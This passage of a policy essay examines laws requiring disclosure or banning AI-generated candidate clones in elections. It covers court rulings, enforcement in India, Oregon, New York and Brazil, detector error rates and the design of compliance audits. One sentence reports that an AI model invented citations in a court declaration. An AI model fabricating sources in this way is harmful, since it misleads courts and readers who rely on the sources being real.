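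$$\frac{3 \times 180}{1920} \approx 28\%.$$

That is nearly three times the height of the Election Commission of India's strip, and the campaign could shrink the notice only by shrinking its slogan. The satire version takes up six lines and more than half the screen.

Mendez left one piece of AB 2839 in force at that stage, the spoken notice for audio-only content. The notice had to play at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings. A few seconds of speech did not overwhelm the message as the giant text did.

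In August 2025 the judge struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. He also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because of Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. That reasoning does not depend on whether labels work or how big they are, and it would also apply to a US state law that copied the platform duties in India's IT Rules.

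Hawaii's law prohibited reckless distribution of deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing votes, unless the media carried a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged the law, and a federal judge held it unconstitutional in January 2026.

Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, though not because a court approved it. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it, and in January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino refused to suspend it. She found that Kohls lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody, which put them outside the law, and that Franson had waited too long to claim urgency. Neither finding addresses whether the law is constitutional. In the same case, the state's misinformation expert submitted a declaration with citations that an AI model had invented. The social media company X filed its own challenge in April 2025. Trackers still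 listed the law in June 2026.

Older rulings on notices help to show what might survive:

| Feature of the rule | What happened in court |
|---|---|
| Ban on deceptive content that may harm a candidate's reputation | Struck down in California and Hawaii |
| Video notice as large as the largest text | Blocked in California |
| Short spoken notice on audio | Left in force in California's 2024 order |
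| Duty on platforms to remove or label | Struck down under Section 230 |
| Four-second notice naming an ad's sponsor | Upheld by the Supreme Court in *Citizens United* (2010) |
| Health warning on a fifth of a soft-drink ad | Blocked on appeal in 2019 |

The soft-drink case is relevant to any state considering the ECI's 10 percent rule. San Francisco wanted warnings to cover 20 percent of each advertisement, and the appeals court objected that the city's own evidence suggested a warning half that size would work. A state that required 10 percent for campaign clones would need evidence that a 5 percent label would be less effective.

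The plaintiffs in these cases were satirists, a legislator and platforms, so no judge had to decide what a state may require of a candidate who uses a synthetic version of herself. Her case would be weaker than Kohls's, because she wants voters to take the clip seriously and a short factual notice does not spoil her message the way it spoils a parody. Michigan's plain notice on paid ads looks more like the sponsor notice in *Citizens United* than like AB 2839, and has a fair chance of being upheld. Brazil's ban would have almost no chance in a US court, because it punishes accurate, labelled speech by a candidate about herself.

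### A ban or a label

The Bolsonaro video is a stronger argument for a ban than any hostile deepfake could be. Everybody who heard its opening knew that he was not speaking, but the video was still worth showing because his face and voice had an effect that a spokesman reading the same lines would not have had. Clark and Lewandowsky's participants similarly kept relying on a confession that they accepted was fake. If a clone still influences viewers who have seen a good notice, a regulator who objects to that influence has to forbid the clone. A ban also spares candidates from having to choose between losing trust by labelling a clone and keeping trust by hiding it. And it gives voters a simple rule that any realistic clone in an advertisement is illegitimate.

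There are good replies to this argument. Campaigns can influence voters without deceiving them, and have always used music, staged embraces and famous friends to move people who know what is going on. The simple rule also fails in practice, since voters have to recognize a clone before they can distrust it. A campaign willing to hide its clones under a labelling rule will also hide them under a ban, so a ban would eliminate the labelled clones first.

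Some of those uses are valuable. In 2024 Jennifer Wexton, a member of the US Congress who had lost most of her speech to a neurological disease, addressed the House of Representatives using a clone of her own voice. As worded, the Brazilian resolution would bar a candidate in her position from making an advertisement that way, whatever notice it carried.

Those who want only a labeling requirement can point to her, to Khan's speeches from prison, and to the Tamil listener who can now understand a candidate's promises. Labeling allows all of these uses, tells voters what they are hearing, and lets them judge it for themselves. In the United States, it may also be the only kind of rule that courts will accept.

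But labelling alone works only if people see the label and it corrects their mistake. Someone who picks up a call late or sees a cropped picture may miss it. The father's video poses the hardest problem for a labelling rule because the endorsement itself is invented, and even a perfect label would amount to the campaign admitting that it made up a dead man's opinion.

Supporters of labelling and supporters of prohibition are mostly arguing about different uses of synthetic media. Labelling is clearly better for the dub, because the underlying claim is true and a ban would destroy something useful. The case for prohibition is strongest for simulated personal contact and for new opinions attributed to people who cannot approve them. The best-targeted part of Brazil's rules is the clause against simulating a conversation with a real person, which would cover the two-way agents but not the dub.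 Brazil also has a general ban that covers everything realistic, unless the court decides that a convention does not count.

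## Checking compliance and enforcing the rule

Neither a ban nor a labelling rule affects a clone that nobody finds. Enforcement takes five steps: finding the content, establishing that it is synthetic, establishing who authorized it, checking the label, and acting in time. The table shows who mostly does each step.

| Step | India | New York | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the content | Voters, rivals, fact-checkers, platforms | Reporters and rivals | Lawyers for rival campaigns |
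| Establish that it is synthetic | Platforms and fact-checkers | State board of elections or a judge | An electoral judge |
| Establish who authorized it | ECI, using party records | The board or a judge | An electoral judge |
| Check the label | ECI and platforms | The board or a judge | An electoral judge |
| Act | Party, platform, police or court | The board or a judge | Platform or electoral court |

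### Finding the content

Indian voters can use a phone app, C-Vigil, to report breaches of the Model Code of Conduct, which binds parties once the ECI announces an election. Between 15 March and 19 April 2026, during the campaigns in four states and the territory of Puducherry, people filed 323,099 complaints, LatestLY (2026) reports. Officials resolved about 96 percent of them within the target of 100 minutes. These complaints cover every kind of breach, and the ECI did not say how many involved synthetic media. Voters also complain only when something looks wrong, and the people who received iToConnect's calls in 2023 had no reason to complain because they thought the candidate had phoned.

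In New York, reporters did much of the searching for AI-generated campaign videos. Hughes (2026), in *Democrats file complaint over Blakeman's AI-generated campaign ads*, writes that Newsday had identified at least 17 videos with apparent AI content that Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor posted between 1 January and 17 July. Platforms have little reason to search because state law, in the text published by the New York State Senate, exempts websites that carry deceptive media provided by someone else.

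Rivals have the strongest motive to complain. Oregon's 2024 labelling law had produced three known cases by October 2026, and all three began with complaints from people with a stake in an election: a candidate in another district, a donor to the candidate depicted, and a consultant whose firm had received about $20,000 from another candidate's campaign. Their motives don't make the complaints wrong, but rivals can report only what they see, and they don't see most phone calls and private messages.

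Brazil's TSE made agreements with seven technology companies for the 2024 municipal elections and sent complaints through a joint coordination centre. Even so, researchers at NetLab, at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, found that detecting violations at scale remained difficult.

### Establishing that it is synthetic

In October 2026 a supporter of Julia Brim-Edwards, who was running for chair of Multnomah County in Oregon, complained about a photograph that made her look grey and grim. A political action committee called Don't Rank Julia had posted it without an AI notice. According to OPB's *Did a Multnomah County opposition campaign violate state AI disclosure law?* (2026), the file's metadata indicated it was "made with Google AI", and two online detectors also classified it as AI-generated. A major donor to the committee said the volunteer who designed its website had told her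 the photo was "edited in Photoshop, not AI".

The metadata tag is the strongest evidence because the committee had no reason to add it itself. A missing tag would have been much weaker evidence, since uploading a file or taking a screenshot can remove it. New York's law avoids the argument about Photoshop by covering software in general.

Officials can also make the opposite mistake. The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon Democrats decried a deepfake* (2026) describes an allegation about a Washington County candidate that spread before the evidence for it was discredited.

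Automatic detectors make false accusations common when most content is genuine. Suppose that a platform checks 10,000 campaign clips, of which 500 are synthetic. Its detector catches 90 percent of the synthetic clips and wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine ones. It then flags 450 synthetic clips and 475 genuine ones, so the chance that a flagged clip is synthetic is

$$\frac{450}{450+475} \approx 49\%.$$

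A detector like this is useful for choosing which clips a person should examine. A platform that removed everything it flagged would take down more genuine clips than synthetic ones, and some of the synthetic clips it removed would be lawful.

### Establishing who authorized it

The Oregon case closest to candidate-authorized cloning concerns Brooke West, a candidate for the Deschutes County Commission. The state is investigating whether she used AI-generated images of herself in campaign materials without disclosing it. The images were on her own campaign website, so there is little doubt about who authorized them. Bend Source quotes the complainant's proposal that officials ask West who took the photographs, where and when they were taken, and who appears in them. This is a sensible request because these details exist for any genuine photograph, and the campaign is best placed to supply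 them.

Oregon's definition could still be hard to apply. Under the text published by the Oregon Legislature, the depiction must give a materially different impression from "the unaltered, original version". An image generated entirely by software has no original version, so a judge would have to decide what to compare it with.

Authorization is harder to prove when the clip comes from an account with no declared link to a campaign. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) found clips attacking opposition politicians in Assam on Instagram pages with names like "assam.stories". A party worker, a paid supplier or a supporter could run such a page. VanderHart's *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (2026) notes that a supporter made the AI videos that drew attention to Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles.

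The ECI can ask an Indian party for its internal records of AI material. If a clip is missing from them, either somebody else made it or the party left it out. The ECI could test the records by picking AI clips from the party's Instagram account and checking whether the records include them. If they don't, the party's denials about other clips deserve little weight.

New York lets depicted candidates sue a publisher who "knew or should have known" that the material was deceptive, according to the bill text in LegiScan's *NY S09678*. A campaign therefore cannot avoid liability by saying that it never asked how its supplier made the video.

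### Checking the label

Hughes reports that many of Blakeman's AI videos carried a disclosure at the end and some carried none. City & State pointed out that the tag his campaign belatedly added to the *South Park* video appeared only in the post on X, not in the video itself. An inspector who looked at the post would count the video as labelled, even though someone who received only the video would see no label.

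Platforms' own labels depend heavily on the people who make and upload the content. Meta said in 2024 that it would add an "AI info" label when it detected standard AI indicators in a file or when the uploader disclosed the use of AI. The first method fails if the tool never added the indicators or an app removed them, and the second fails if the uploader says nothing. None of the 19 Indian election videos The Quint collected had a platform label.

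LeeYouk cites an audit of test uploads in which platforms missed about two in five of the files that contained something to detect.

A platform label can work when the system receives the right information. The Texas Tribune (2026) found YouTube's "Altered or synthetic content" notice on a parody video that showed President Trump as a baby. In the same primary season, Senator John Cornyn posted an AI video without disclosure that showed his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog."

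### Acting in time

India has two three-hour deadlines, the ECI's for parties and one in the IT Rules for platforms. The IT Rules require platforms to remove unlawful content within three hours of a court order or an authorized government notice, down from 36 hours. Waghre points out that the ECI's May 2024 advisory did not say how anyone should notify a party or what counted as notice. A party could argue that its three hours had never started.

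Both deadlines also ignore the time before the notice. Suppose that a clip receives half of its eventual views in the first six hours, half of the remainder in the next six, and so on. The share of views it has received after $t$ hours is

$$1 - 2^{-t/6}.$$

| Notice arrives after | Time allowed for removal | Views before removal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 hours | 36 hours | 99.9% |
| 21 hours | 3 hours | 94% |
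| 3 hours | 3 hours | 50% |

In an invented example, cutting the removal time by 33 hours prevents about 6 percent of a clip's views, and finding the clip 18 hours sooner prevents a further 44 percent. Some clips spread more slowly than this one, but a government that wants to limit exposure would usually gain more from faster detection than from a shorter removal deadline.

A short deadline also encourages platforms to remove lawful speech. Akash Karmakar, a partner at the law firm Panag & Babu, called the three-hour limit "practically impossible" and said it left no time to think a case through. Platforms will often remove whatever a notice names, because leaving unlawful material online risks their legal protection, while removing a lawful advertisement risks only a complaint from the campaign. The Quint reports that the limit was not in the draft amendments, and that the news outlet MediaNama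 filed an information request to learn whether the ministry had consulted anybody about it.

The remedy should fit the breach. If a campaign has dubbed its candidate accurately but left off the label, an order to add the label gives voters the missing information and keeps the speech available. Removal makes more sense for a clone that gives the wrong voting date or an endorsement that the depicted person never approved. Whoever removes the content should keep a copy, tell the campaign which rule it broke, and offer an appeal that ends before polling day.

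Enforcers need to take particular care with satire. Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican congressional primary in Oregon in May 2026, posted unlabelled AI videos of his opponents. One, which had more than 300,000 views by July, shows Governor Tina Kotek with glowing red eyes and a congresswoman with claws. Lockwood called the investigation censorship, and he probably has the better argument on that video, because Oregon's duty applies to depictions that a reasonable person would believe are real. His AI-generated scene of rioters attacking Trump supporters in Portland is a harder case.

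### Content posted before the campaign

In February 2026 the BJP's Assam unit shared an AI video in which the state's chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shoots at framed photographs of men in skullcaps. The Model Code had not yet taken effect, because the ECI did not announce the election until 15 March. The party deleted the video after widespread criticism, without any election official having to act. But public anger is an unreliable way to enforce rules, especially against flattering clips that anger nobody.

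American laws have the same gap. Cornyn posted his "show dog" video on 21 January, 41 days before the Texas primary, but the state's ban covers only the 30 days before an election. Maryland's ban applies all year, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026). A year-round ban restricts more speech, but this is less of a concern when the rule only requires a label. India's IT Rules apply outside election periods. An election commission could also require parties to label synthetic media on their official accounts at all times, because parties use those accounts to campaign all year.

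### Three counts from India's 2026 elections

The Quint's fact-checkers searched by keyword for AI videos about the elections in Assam, West Bengal, Kerala and Tamil Nadu. They found at least 19 from January to April that neither the poster nor the platform had labelled. Several came from official accounts of the BJP, Congress and the DMK. Some were ordinary promotion, such as videos of party manifestos, and did not appear to spread false information.

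The Quint called the unlabelled posts by parties a direct violation of the ECI's guidelines. That is probably right for posts made during the campaign, but the IT Rules took effect only on 20 February and the Model Code on 15 March, so some of the 19 items may have appeared before either applied. The collection also includes attacks and jokes by ordinary users, so it is not a count of candidate-authorized material.

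In a study of the Assam campaign, the Foundation Diaspora in Action for Human Rights and Democracy (DAHRD), a civil-society group based in the Netherlands, classified 432 Facebook and Instagram posts as likely AI-generated. The posts had 45.4 million views in total, or about 105,000 each on average. DAHRD also counted 31 deepfakes of Gaurav Gogoi, the leading opposition candidate for chief minister, and said that official party and ministerial accounts had spread some of the material.

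DAHRD's count is of "likely" AI-made posts because the group inferred the use of AI from several signals and had no access to the makers' files. The number of views is also not the number of people in Assam who saw the posts, since one person can account for many views and viewers may live elsewhere. The count covers AI-made posts in general, so someone would have to check each post for a label before a regulator could use it to assess labelling.

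On 19 April the ECI said that it had "identified and acted upon" more than 11,000 social media posts since 15 March. LatestLY reported that all of them had been removed, but the ECI's statement lists police cases, clarifications and rebuttals alongside removals. The posts also included breaches of the Model Code, threats to law and order, and false stories about the voting process, made with or without AI.

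| Count | Place | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Quint, 19 videos | Four states | January to April | AI videos without labels that a search found |
| DAHRD, 432 posts | Assam | The campaign and the preceding months | Posts likely made with AI |
| ECI, over 11,000 posts | Four states and Puducherry | 15 March to 19 April | Problem posts of many kinds |

DAHRD says it documented 119 alleged breaches of the Model Code on which officials took no action. This claim cannot be checked against the ECI's total of 11,000 posts, because the ECI did not list them. That total could include all, some or none of DAHRD's 432 posts.

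To make its total useful, the ECI would have to publish one row for each post, with an archived copy, the account type and party, and the times of posting, notice and action. Each row should also give the rule broken, the evidence that AI made the post, whether it carried a label, and what officials did. Researchers could then match the list against the other two. To calculate a violation rate, they would also need the total number of AI posts the parties published, which no list of violations contains.

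### The charge of uneven enforcement

Between 10:58 and 11:04 p.m. on the night before voting in Maharashtra's November 2024 election, the BJP's official account posted what it described as leaked audio of people, including a member of a rival party, discussing a scam. Analyses by the fact-checkers BOOM and Logically Facts suggested that AI had generated at least three of the clips. Waghre found no public evidence that the ECI acted, and the posts were still online in January 2026. None of the ECI's later advisories referred directly to the incident.

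Critics charge more broadly that the ECI favours the BJP, including in its revisions of the electoral rolls. The known police cases over AI videos involved the Aam Aadmi Party and Congress, both opponents of the BJP. But the police, not the ECI, opened those cases, and the record is not all one-sided. In April 2024 the ECI ordered X to take down posts, and it reportedly wrote to the presidents of both the BJP and Congress about breaches of the Model Code.

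The ECI's April 2026 statement told all parties and candidates to use AI responsibly, but it does not show that the ECI enforced the rule evenly. A total with no breakdown by party cannot show whether it did, and neither can a set of cases that critics chose because officials did nothing. Still, the ECI's inaction on the Maharashtra audio is hard to explain as an oversight, because the clips came from an official account, two fact-checkers had analysed them, and the ECI had more than a year to act or explain itself.

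### The American midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project released three counts of ads made or enhanced with AI. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* reports 33 as of May, 48 percent of which carried an AI notice. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 by 4 September, of which 31 percent had a notice, and the unlabelled ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports 220 by 11 October, with fewer than 30 percent disclosing AI.

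By May, about 16 of the 33 ads the project had found carried an AI notice. By September, 51 of 164 did, so only about 35 of the 131 ads added in between, or 27 percent, had one. Campaigns may have become less willing to disclose, or the project's way of finding ads may have changed as press coverage grew. It found ads partly by searching for AI notices, which favours labelled ads, and partly through news reports, which may favour controversial ones. The counts also include ads that no law required anyone to label.

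Republican candidates and groups sponsored 81 percent of the ads in the October count. An impartial regulator would therefore open more cases against Republicans, which would look partisan. The regulator would counter that suspicion better by publishing the share of each party's unlabelled ads that led to action than by publishing the number of cases.

New York's Democratic chair, Jay Jacobs, filed a complaint about Blakeman's videos with the state Board of Elections on 10 August. City & State's *State Democratic Party files formal complaint over Blakeman's AI use* (2026) reports that he also accused the campaign of paying for them with public matching funds, of which Blakeman had received millions. The campaign said the videos were satire. The board declined to comment and does not appear to have announced a decision before the vote on 3 November. As late as 25 September, Goldin described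 a Blakeman ad that had no AI notice.

Jacobs' point about public money suggests a useful sanction, which is to withhold matching funds for each unlabelled ad. A campaign would lose money it needs before the vote, while a fine may arrive months later. New York already has one faster procedure for depicted candidates. Governor Kathy Hochul could have asked a trial judge to order Blakeman to explain in court why the judge should not stop the ads. Nobody can do this when a candidate leaves the label off a clone of herself, so the board's speed matters most in those cases.

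In Oregon a judge can impose a fine of up to $10,000, and the secretary of state can ask a court to stop a violation. The complaint about Lockwood arrived on 15 May, and he lost his primary that month. In late October OPB still described the law as untested. By early November, Maryland officials had received five complaints under their new law and found one violation, a campaign ad that gave voters wrong information (WCBM, *Maryland election officials report few AI deepfakes, but law has limits*, 2026). They may have received only five complaints because there were few deepfakes, or because few voters recognized one and knew where to report it.

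### A small audit

An electoral commission or a university could measure compliance in a few weeks. It would list the official accounts of every party and candidate in the election, then promptly download everything those accounts posted in a fixed period, because campaigns delete posts and add labels after being questioned. It would draw posts at random from the downloads and have two people judge separately whether each one was AI-made, using criteria published in advance. They would continue until they had 200 AI-made posts. If 8 percent of all posts were AI-made, they would need to check about 2,500. At two minutes a post, that is about 83 hours for each person.

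Suppose that 30 of the 200 posts carry a proper label. The compliance rate is $30/200 = 15$ percent. The usual margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.05,$$

so the true rate is probably between 10 and 20 percent. Increasing the sample to 800 would halve the margin.

Even a careful keyword search for unlabelled videos cannot measure the compliance rate. If a search finds 19 unlabelled videos, the rule may have covered 20 videos, in which case almost none complied, or 1,900, in which case 99 percent did. The search is still useful because it proves that violations exist and can identify the accounts responsible.

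The random sample is also biased, because reviewers will miss few AI-made posts that carry a label but may miss good clones that don't. If they overlooked one unlabelled AI post in three, the 170 they found would represent 255, and the true labelling rate would be $30/285$, or about 10.5 percent. An audit of this kind therefore tends to overstate compliance.

Sampling each party separately would also help auditors test claims of uneven enforcement. With 200 AI-made posts from each of two parties, a difference between 15 percent compliance in one party and 25 percent in the other would be too large to attribute to chance. The auditors could then check how often officials acted on each party's unlabelled posts.

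Phone calls and personalized WhatsApp videos don't appear on public accounts, so the commission could require suppliers to keep the recordings for a few months and let auditors choose which ones to review. It could also recruit several hundred voters to save every political call and message they receive, which would reveal clones missing from the parties' records.
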